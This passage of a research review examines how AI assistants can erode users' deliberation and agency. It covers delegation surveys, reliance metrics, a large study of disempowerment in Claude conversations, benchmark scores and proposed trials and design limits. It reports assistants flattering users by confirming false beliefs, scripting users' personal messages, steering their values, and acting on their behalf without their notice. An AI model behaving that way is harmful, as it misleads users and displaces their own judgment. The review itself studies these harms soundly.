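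Margondai and colleagues also respond to the objection that people have always worried about new tools. The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. They argue that AI can take over much more of a decision than earlier tools could, that companies often design it to maximise use, and that it builds up a model of its user while the user gets less practice. The point about maximising use is weaker for a company that sells subscriptions. The point about user models describes always-present assistants well, but a better model also improves the help, so the point explains how dependence could keep growing more than it shows that the dependence is bad.

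### What people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 American adults who had used AI each rated nine of 45 tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. They said how much of each one they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), with 2 meaning a moderate amount.

| Area | Average amount people would delegate |
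| --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of their ratings and "none" in 16%. For mental health and emotional support, 32% chose "none".

After accounting for trust, area of life and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people didn't want to delegate a task any less when they thought it affected their identity, their long-term well-being or those they cared about. Philosophers who defend autonomy might expect people to hold on to the decisions that matter most to who they are. Trust in the AI mattered far more, and each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more delegation. Worry that life would become less exciting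 or fulfilling reduced delegation, but only by 0.08 per point.

People also wanted to delegate more of a task if they had already used AI for it. They may have found that it worked well, been keener from the start, or come to prefer delegating because it had become a habit. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

When people described how they wanted the AI to work, many asked it to do much of the job without taking over completely. One wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming anything. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and present it as a common wish. About two-thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration, and a quarter combined that with asking the AI to carry out the task. But only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted,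 but if they didn't, people care less about having the final say than the term suggests.

Most of the sample (62%) had a positive attitude towards AI, all the tasks were hypothetical, and each task had fewer than 60 ratings on average. The high score for communication therefore can't show how people would feel about an assistant that turns down their friends. A survey of preferences also can't show whether those preferences are good ones, which the three-condition test is meant to assess.

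### Many people advised by a few models

Suppose Sam invites six people to dinner, all of whom have had a hard week. Each person's assistant reasonably recommends an evening of rest, and nobody comes. Without the assistants, some would probably have gone anyway, and they might have been glad they did.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare this sort of risk to "algorithmic monoculture". They credit the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who argued in 2021 that society can be worse off when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if each becomes more accurate. One reason is that they make the same mistakes.

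In an invented example, 100 households each have to judge whether the same builder is honest. Unaided, each household is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so about 30 of them get it wrong. If they all ask an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each household is more likely to be right. But when the assistant is wrong, all 100 households are wrong, and none of them is left to warn the others. If the unaided households compared notes and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99% of the time. Households that share the assistant would still be right only 90% of the time, because they all have the same answer. Real neighbours read the same reviews and repeat the same rumours, so their majority would be right less often than the unaided majority in this example.

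People also learn from others who live differently. Mill called for "different experiments of living" and thought the few people whose experiments improve on normal practice benefit everyone else. If the same few models advise everyone, there may be fewer such experiments to learn from.

There is little evidence that this is happening to everyday decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which generative AI improved individuals' stories or ideas but made different people's work more alike. They say that nobody knows how widely people delegate real decisions to AI, and that convergence isn't inevitable. It depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' advice is, how far the models adapt to each user, and how often people follow the advice.

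Personalisation should help keep people's choices varied, since an assistant that tells Nora to rest may tell her well-rested sister to go out. But it could still give rest the same priority over friendship for both of them, and a few developers would then have influenced how millions of people weigh the two. People were choosing alike long before AI, though. Mill complained in 1859 that they asked what was usual for someone in their position instead of what they would prefer. An assistant that showed people options their neighbours had never considered would make their choices less alike.

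Convergence could also reinforce itself, because developers will train future models on the behaviour of people advised by today's models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that developers can remove AI-written text from training data but can't recover what people would have done without the advice.

### What makes a handover more worrying

A decision expresses a person's values when two sensible people with the same facts could decide differently because they care about different things. Choosing between resting and seeing a friend involves values far more than reordering coffee does. To recommend either option, the assistant has to decide how much rest and friendship each matter, and if the user doesn't tell it, those weights come from somewhere else. Researchers count acting on value judgments that aren't one's own as part of disempowerment. Raz's second condition is also hardest to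 meet for decisions that express values.

It also matters whether the person can reverse the decision. Someone who lets an assistant pick her phone plan can switch next month, but she can't easily undo the sale of a house or a message that ends a relationship. Luettgau and colleagues' trial suggests that people may not become more careful on their own when a step is irreversible. Small decisions can also add up to something permanent. If Nora keeps declining Sam's invitations, Sam may stop inviting her.

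Delegation is safer when the person can check the result. If the assistant sends Nora to the wrong platform, she finds out within minutes and trusts it less next time. She learns from such corrections where it passes Raz's test, but she gets none if it misjudges what an evening with Sam is worth. Patients often can't check their doctors' decisions either, but qualifications and liability partly make up for that, and assistants have no real equivalent yet.

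Finally, the person may have handed the decision over without knowing it. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes situations in which decisions shift to an AI system, or in which the system influences them without the person realising. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between settings that a robot's user chooses and changes that the robot starts by itself, which are harder for the user to see. This lack of awareness may be the most serious feature, because a person who doesn't know that she has delegated a decision has no reason to check it or take it back.

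When Nora turns Sam down once, the decision expresses her values and is hard to check, but she knows she sent the refusal and can still write to him on Wednesday to say she has changed her mind. After a year of refusals, Sam may have stopped asking, and Nora may never have noticed that she had left the friendship to her assistant.

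## How to measure a loss of deliberation

Asking Nora whether she still thinks her decisions through wouldn't be enough, because she may not have noticed a change. People are only moderately good at reporting how much they rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Researchers therefore look at behaviour, such as whether people catch the AI's mistakes. These measures are all indirect, because deliberation happens in someone's head.

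### Comparing answers before and after advice

In most laboratory studies, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this set-up, called the judge-advisor framework, to older research on how people take advice from each other.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

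weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Nora guesses that a weekend in Lisbon will cost €600. Her assistant estimates €1,000, and she settles on €900. She has moved €300 of a possible €400, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the assistant and 1 if she had adopted its figure. If her first guess had also been €1,000, the weight of advice would be undefined, because there would be no difference between her guess and the assistant's estimate.

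The weight of advice measures influence, but not whether the influence was good. If the weekend ends up costing €650, Nora was wrong to move her estimate so far, but her weight of advice is still 0.75.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures for questions with right and wrong answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both, and counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice:

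relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose Nora judges whether each of 100 messages is a scam, sees her assistant's verdict, and judges again.

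| Nora's first answer | Assistant's advice | Messages | What Nora does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 34 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 3 |
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer |

She accepted 34 of the AI's 40 corrections, a relative AI reliance of 0.85, but resisted only 3 of its 10 mistakes, a relative self-reliance of 0.30.

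Simpler measures would hide this. Nora's accuracy rises from 55% to 82%, which looks like a success. Her final answer matches the assistant's in 91 cases, but in 50 of those she already agreed before seeing its advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) objects to measures that use only the advice and the final decision, because they can't distinguish recognising good advice from happening to agree with it.

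The two measures together also show how well Nora tells good advice from bad. She gives way 85% of the time when the assistant is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, so she responds only slightly differently to good and bad advice. The measures would add up to about 1 for someone who gave way at random and to 2 for someone with perfect judgment. Nora's add up to 1.15, which is 0.85 for giving way when the assistant is right plus 0.30 for holding firm when it is wrong.

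Researchers need both measures because something that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, but they are consistent with examples making all advice more convincing, whether or not it was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall without helping people catch mistakes. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that wasn't significant.

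To calculate these measures, researchers must know which advice is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used simple AI advisers that were each right in exactly 35 of 50 test cases. Their 348 participants predicted outcomes such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a short profile. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read the advice and its explanation, identified the facts it mentioned to show they had read it, and answered again. When several advisers agreed, people tended to rely on them too much, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

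Park and colleagues note that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Researchers can still use the weight of advice in these cases, because it requires only a scale. If Nora rates her wish to see Sam at 7 out of 10, then lowers it to 3 after her assistant argues for a 2, the weight of advice is 0.8. That would show that the assistant influenced her a great deal, but someone would still have to judge whether that influence was appropriate.

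### When the assistant speaks first

All of these measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice, because otherwise researchers can't measure whether they switched. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked people to decide first.

An always-present assistant usually gives its recommendation at the start of a decision, so its log contains only the recommendation and what the user decided. As with acceptance rates, more such data wouldn't show what the user would have decided without the recommendation.

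Researchers could capture a user's own first answer by randomly delaying some suggestions. The assistant would record its recommendation as usual but hide it until the user had drafted her own reply. It could then show the recommendation before the reply went out. Researchers would have a first answer, the advice and a final answer for each of these cases, so they could calculate the weight of advice or, where a right answer exists, the two reliance measures.

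The delay can also be used to measure the effect of speaking first. Suppose an assistant would recommend declining 200 invitations sent to a group of users. It speaks immediately about 100 of them, chosen at random, and users decline 75. It holds back its advice on the other 100, and users decline 40 in their first drafts. Because the invitations were split at random, speaking first produced about 35 extra refusals. It must have changed at least that many decisions, and possibly more if it also led a few people to accept invitations they would otherwise have declined. The comparison gives only an average effect for the group, so it can't show which of the 75 refusals the assistant caused or whether it changed Nora's decision about Tuesday.

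If the assistant asked for the user's first answer with a pop-up saying "What do you think?", she would think more than she otherwise would, which would change the behaviour the researchers meant to measure. They would do better to leave the invitation in the inbox as if there were no assistant. A user who is used to getting help may still wait for it, and that wait would be worth recording. Researchers would also have to exempt urgent matters such as fraud alerts.

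### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can show how people respond to advice under controlled conditions, but not how often problems occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such problems in 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

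They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could lead him to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure him into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't what he cares about. Or it could write a public comment for him that doesn't express his view, and he submits it because he is short of time.

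This definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to a person in a particular situation, whereas deskilling concerns what she is able to do. The man with the public comment still had the skill to write his own. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her, or act on it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. Similarly, when children defer to their parents or patients to their doctors, they are disempowered only if this leaves them with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions they wouldn't endorse.

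The definition also differs from a loss of deliberation. Nora could think hard about an invitation and still reach a false conclusion because her assistant misled her, or accept a draft without thinking and do what she would have wanted. The study therefore measures some of the harm that a loss of deliberation might cause, but not the loss itself.

A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

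| Risk | Example of a mild case | Example of a severe case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The AI lets a wrong statistic pass | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

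It also rated four factors that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

To check the model's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. The two ratings matched in 74% of them and were within one level of each other in 96%. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because many of the results depend on whether a conversation was rated mild or moderate. In a separate check, the screening step removed 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

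Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe risk, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Such low rates are hard to estimate accurately. Out of 100,000 conversations, 76 would have a severe rating for reality distortion. If 50 of those ratings were wrong, the true rate would be about a third as high. The larger model would only have to misrate 0.7% of the conversations that passed the screening this way, which a check of 50 conversations could easily miss. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

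Moderate and severe cases together were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development. These differences between topics are more trustworthy than any single rate, because rating errors would have to vary a lot by topic to produce them.

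The researchers also grouped the conversations and had a model summarise each group. Most reality distortion came from the AI agreeing too readily with the user's existing beliefs, and invention was rare. These conversations often escalated, with each confirmation leading to a bigger claim. In action distortion, the AI usually wrote complete scripts for the user. Some users asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic interest, and the AI gave them exact wording, emojis, and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Nora's assistant did something similar, on a much smaller scale, when it wrote to Sam.

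Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had actually happened. For action distortion, this was 0.018% of conversations. People sent a message the AI had written and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". For reality distortion, it was 0.048%. These users acted on false beliefs, for example by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions, and mostly went on believing them. The researchers found no confirmed cases of value judgment distortion, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they could find a case only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation.

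In a separate set of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had acted on false beliefs. Conversations in which people had taken actions that didn't fit their values were rated much lower, presumably because the researchers identified them by the users' regret. Ratings given before users know how a decision turned out are therefore a poor guide to whether the help was good. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

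Anthropic trains its assistants partly with a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would favour. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts written to get an AI to take over. Choosing the replies it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so the model neither reflected users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

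The risks also seem to have grown. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was spread over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. More people were discussing personal matters, though the rates also rose within those topics. Different people may also have been giving ratings. As models get better at basic tasks, fewer people complain about simple failures, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common overall.

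The biggest gap is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, without knowing what the user did afterwards, what she had been like before, or what she came to regret a month later. In Nora's case, each refusal would be a separate exchange about a minor matter, and the classifier would probably rate every one as no risk or mild. The scale reserves "severe" for people who hand over many decisions, but the classifier can count only those within a single conversation. An assistant that acts in small steps over a year could therefore take over a large part of someone's life without producing one alarming transcript. The study also covered chatbot conversations, which people usually start themselves, and not suggestions that arrive unasked.

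### Benchmarks of how models behave

The Claude study can't show whether another company's assistant would have behaved better, because each assistant has different users with different problems. A benchmark removes that difference by giving every model the same messages. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours they think support a person's ability to shape her own future. A model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 marked each reply out of 10, deducting points for specific faults. The scores are given as percentages.

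| Behaviour | What the test message contains | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user with an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, weighs it against money | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | One false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | A stressed user asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | A student asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
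| Maintain social boundaries | A user proposes that the AI become a partner or adviser | 33.0 |
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2 |

The test on important decisions comes closest to measuring delegation. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on it, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. They were the least likely to accept that someone might care more about a palindrome than about money. A company's models can therefore be careful about taking over a decision and still push their own idea of what matters.

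Newer models were better in some ways and worse in others. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10%. On maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 90%, but its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 12.7%. All the models tested are more than a year old, so the scores don't show how Muse or dots perform today.

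To check the marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, o3's marks agreed with the average human mark at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. o3's marking is therefore more consistent than a single person's would be, but people don't agree much about what supporting someone's agency looks like. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer lower-scoring models. For example, an experienced user who knows her request is vague may want a best guess instead of a question. The researchers ask developers not to treat the benchmark as a leaderboard or try to maximise the scores.

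In every test, the user sends one message and the model replies once, so none would detect a decision like the one Nora's assistant made before she had asked for anything. A closer test would give the model a week of someone's messages and check whether its unrequested notification revealed how it had weighed rest against friendship. That test would still measure only the assistant's behaviour, and it would take a study of people to show whether those who use a high-scoring model deliberate more.

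### Measuring change over months

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out that a person's hundredth encounter with an algorithm may be quite unlike the first. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed took this into account. They define four effects that a trial should separate. The scores below are invented, and all four groups make their decisions in the same month.

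| Group | Past use of the assistant | Has it now | Good decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | None | No | 60 |
| New | None | Yes | 70 |
| Regular | Six months | Yes | 66 |
| Withdrawn | Six months | No | 55 |

The global effect (+6 here) compares regular users with people who never had the assistant. The immediate effect (+10) compares new users with people who never had it. The habituation effect (−4) compares regular users with new ones, and the skilling effect (−5) compares people who have lost the assistant with people who never had it. The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a modest benefit, but not that the benefit was shrinking or that people who lost the assistant were worse off than if they had never used it.

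A withdrawal test measures the skilling effect if it has a comparison group. The withdrawal experiments so far have lasted minutes or weeks, or have followed small groups of doctors. A better test would follow people long enough after withdrawal to distinguish a few days of annoyance from a lasting change.

Many trials randomize whether a person gets help with each decision. This is efficient, but it gives biased results if earlier help affects later decisions, because everyone in the trial then has some experience with the algorithm and nobody uses it constantly. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error in a simple model of growing automation bias. Suppose constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to go along with an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, and the trial gives help with half of the decisions. In the long run, the trial would understate the algorithm's effect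 on accuracy by 8 percentage points. The random delays described above have the same weakness. They can show how much a suggestion influences someone who is used to the assistant, but not how having the assistant has changed her.

The trial understates the benefit because, in the model, automation bias makes decisions more accurate. Someone who stops checking an algorithm that is right 90% of the time will often do better than someone who checks it badly. Anyone who measured only the quality of decisions would therefore count this loss of deliberation as an improvement.

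Researchers can detect a loss of deliberation by planting a few wrong suggestions, called seeded errors, and counting how many of them people catch, much as Shaw and Nave did in their experiments on cognitive surrender. In everyday life, a seeded error has to be harmless, reversible and easy to check. For example, an assistant might tell Nora she is free on Friday when her calendar contains a concert. If she then accepted an invitation for that day, the assistant would cancel her acceptance before it reached anyone. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, and the errors would have to be rare, or people would start checking everything and the test would no longer reflect normal use. If 1% of suggestions were seeded errors and Nora received ten suggestions a day, she would see about three errors a month, which is too few to judge her individually but enough to compare groups of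 several hundred people.

Researchers can't seed errors in judgments that express values, such as how much Sam's friendship is worth, but they could ask people later whether they would decide the same way again. People may regret a good decision because it turned out badly, so researchers would learn more by comparing regret over decisions where the assistant spoke first with regret over similar ones where it was delayed. If Nora has no regrets, the suggestions may have changed what she wants, so researchers could ask her once, show her how the decision came about, and ask again.

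### One trial for a proactive assistant

A single trial could combine these methods. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people who have never used an always-present assistant, randomly divide them into five equal groups, and follow them for nine months.

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Assistant speaks first | Assistant speaks first |
| Never | Assistant hidden | Assistant hidden |
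| Late start | Assistant hidden | Assistant speaks first |
| Withdrawn | Assistant speaks first | Assistant hidden |
| On request | Assistant answers only when asked | Assistant answers only when asked |

This is a simplified version of what Wang and Baiocchi call a stepped double wedge, in which people start and stop at many different times. The first two weeks of month 7 would provide estimates of all four of their effects. Comparing the "always" and "on request" groups would show the added effect of the assistant speaking first, and the rest of the final three months would show whether any loss after withdrawal fades.

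A hidden assistant reads the same messages as a visible one and records what it would have suggested, but shows the user nothing. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. It lets researchers compare the same kind of decision in every group, such as all the invitations the assistant would have recommended declining.

It would also help with a problem their method doesn't solve. They assume that the algorithm stays the same and doesn't adapt to the person, and they acknowledge that large language models break both assumptions. Researchers could keep the underlying model fixed for nine months, but each assistant's memory of its user would still grow. If the assistant has been reading silently for six months, late starters get one that already has a fair amount of information about them. The difference between them and the "always" group would then come mostly from changes in the people,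 but partly from that group's assistants, which would also have learned from its responses.

In the groups with a visible assistant, about a fifth of suggestions, chosen at random, would arrive late, and about one in a hundred would contain a harmless error. The researchers would measure usefulness and deliberation side by side.

| Usefulness | Deliberation |
| --- | --- |
| Hours spent on planning, messages and errands | Share of seeded errors caught |
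| Bills, appointments and replies missed | How far speaking first changes decisions |
| Money saved or wasted | Reasons the person can give the next day, for and against |
| Satisfaction with how things turned out | Regret a month later, before and after learning how the decision came about |
| Whether people would pay to keep the assistant | Quality and persistence when the assistant is hidden |

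Both columns are needed because the right-hand column alone would favor an assistant that did nothing, while the left-hand column alone might favor one that nobody ever questioned. The researchers should also decide what they would consider a good trade-off before they see the results, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose a standard that suits them. For example, an assistant that saves four hours a week but reduces the share of errors caught from 50% to 45% might be well worth having.

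Asking people the next day for their reasons for a decision is the most direct of these measures, but also the easiest to distort, since people can invent reasons afterwards. It would work better if the interviewer also asked about the reasons against the decision, because someone who had weighed an invitation should remember what she gave up by accepting or declining it.

The trial would be expensive and somewhat intrusive. With 400 people in each group and one yes-or-no outcome per person, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points, so detecting small effects would require repeated measurements or more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, their design needed about 175 people to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision if past use mattered a lot, and about 3,700 if it mattered little.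 People in the "never" group would have to let software read their messages for nine months without getting any help from it, and those who agree to that may care less about privacy than most.

The researchers would also need to hear from the participants' friends. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that one person's assistant doesn't affect anyone else's decisions, but refusing an invitation can affect whether the sender invites that person again. If Sam stops inviting Nora, she will have fewer invitations to decline and nothing to regret, so her record will look better. A short survey of a few friends chosen by each participant, at the start and again after nine months, could reveal invitations that the friends decided not to send.

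## Limits that keep the assistant useful

Nora could avoid overreliance by deleting her assistant, but then it would no longer find her refunds or catch her double bookings. A good limit reduces overreliance while keeping most of that help. It can apply at any step of the cycle, from what the assistant infers to what it learns from her response. Researchers have mostly tested limits that apply when a person accepts a suggestion, a step that is easy to study in an hour-long experiment.

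### Answering before seeing advice

Friction is a step added to make a person think before accepting a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people about to act on a first impression, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and with what. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

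When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they met some friction. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases without friction and 27% with it, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Friction therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

Across all questions, friction made no significant difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%). Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably hurt slightly when the AI was right. Working backwards from the averages, people got about 72% of those questions right without friction and 67% with it. Let q be the probability that the AI is right. If these figures held elsewhere, friction would improve accuracy when

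19 × (1 − q) > 5 × q,

which means that q must be below about 79%. If accepting a bad suggestion does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the limit rises to about 92%. These are rough figures, because small rounding errors in the averages move them by several points. But they show why friction makes little sense for reordering coffee, where the assistant is nearly always right and a mistake hardly matters.

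Friction may also help least the people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who are the most inclined to skip it. On questions the AI got wrong, the share of completely correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant change. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of friction failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, again particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

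Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a gentler version. They asked 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week and then, without AI, to check eight AI-written passages for errors. One group wrote with an ordinary chatbot. Another started with a chatbot that guided them without writing for them, and could use the ordinary one once their essay contained a position and an argument for it.

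| | Ordinary chatbot | Position first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent checking passages | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% |
| Messages sent to the AI | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Effort reported, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Both groups took about 45 minutes in total. People who had to take a position first were no better at judging the passages overall, but they judged them faster. They reported more effort, but not significantly more frustration or disruption.

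It is less clear that taking a position is why people copied so little. A third group got the ordinary chatbot after the same delays, regardless of what they had written. Of the 60 people who received it in time, 38 hadn't yet met the requirement and 16 hadn't written a word, yet this group copied just as little from the AI (25%). Starting with a chatbot that only guides may be the main reason for the low copying. But Su and colleagues recruited the third group separately, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its members from getting the chatbot they were due.

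A stricter alternative is to keep the two judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) had a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agreed, that was the answer; otherwise, a second person broke the tie. This worked better than showing people the AI's advice in every dataset tested, because people aren't good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect. The method requires a second person's time, and Nora's sister would soon tire of breaking ties. But an assistant could use half of the method by keeping its opinion to itself until Nora has answered, then speaking only if it disagrees about something important.

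### Questions, options and hints

An assistant can also ask Nora a question, show her several options, or give her a hint instead of writing a finished draft, so she does more of the weighing herself.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, without AI, and with six awkward versions of the chatbot. One version answered only with questions. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, it raised people's sense that the text was theirs from 2.0 to about 4.3 out of 5, and the share of their writing they could recall from 38% to 78%. But a paragraph took about six minutes instead of three, and one participant who already knew what to argue found the questions frustrating because they wanted supporting information.

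Asking people to draft their own answer first caused the smallest rise in frustration of the six versions, but it didn't improve recall. The most frustrating version required at least 20 words per request and gave a reply half as long as the request. One person met the minimum by typing strings of single letters, which shows that word count is an easy measure of effort to fake.

All six versions took longer, on average, than writing without AI. Writing alone also gave people the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. So for a short personal message that somebody wants to think about, the best design may be for the assistant not to help. A chatbot that asks questions is easier to justify when the person is stuck or lacks information she needs.

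The benefit of showing several options is harder to assess. It might help, since it would remove the pull of a single finished draft, and Tsuchiya and Baba found that one dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. But the assistant still picks the options and their order. Three polite ways to decline would give Nora more choice of wording, but no more say in whether to go on Thursday. The options need to involve different tradeoffs, such as seeing Sam, resting, or proposing Sunday lunch instead.

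Hints look promising for keeping a skill, as Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment suggested, but they are less useful for catching mistakes. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. This may be because a complete solution shows each step, so the reader can see where it goes wrong. Nora's notification helped with neither aim, since it gave a complete answer with almost none of the working.

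Designers who want to avoid friction entirely could tell users that the assistant might have values of its own. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant after learning this. Such a notice takes seconds to read, but people may stop noticing it by the hundredth suggestion, as they do with most notices.

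### Limits on which inferences shape advice

Other limits apply earlier, to how the assistant uses its user model. An assistant could freely use recorded facts, such as the four late meetings, but leave inferred traits out of its recommendations on personal matters. It would then tell Nora about the meetings but not that she is tired.

The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Kaneko and colleagues' short instruction not to presuppose personal attributes kept most of the benefit of memory. But instructions alone are not always enough, since the models in *InferPriv* kept hinting at sensitive attributes after being told not to overshare. A more reliable method is to withhold the record. When Nora's assistant books a hotel, the software could pass on "needs a refrigerator" and leave out the diagnosis. This works for saved memories, which Muse's "forget" control also covers, but not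 for traits the model infers from the current conversation.

A separate limit could apply to persuasion. Nora may be happy for her assistant to use what it knows about her to decide what to tell her, but not to choose the reasons she will find hardest to resist. Both uses draw on the same data, so a company would have to test which one the assistant is doing. It could give the assistant the same facts about an invitation with different user models, and check whether the recommendation stays the same while the arguments change to suit each user.

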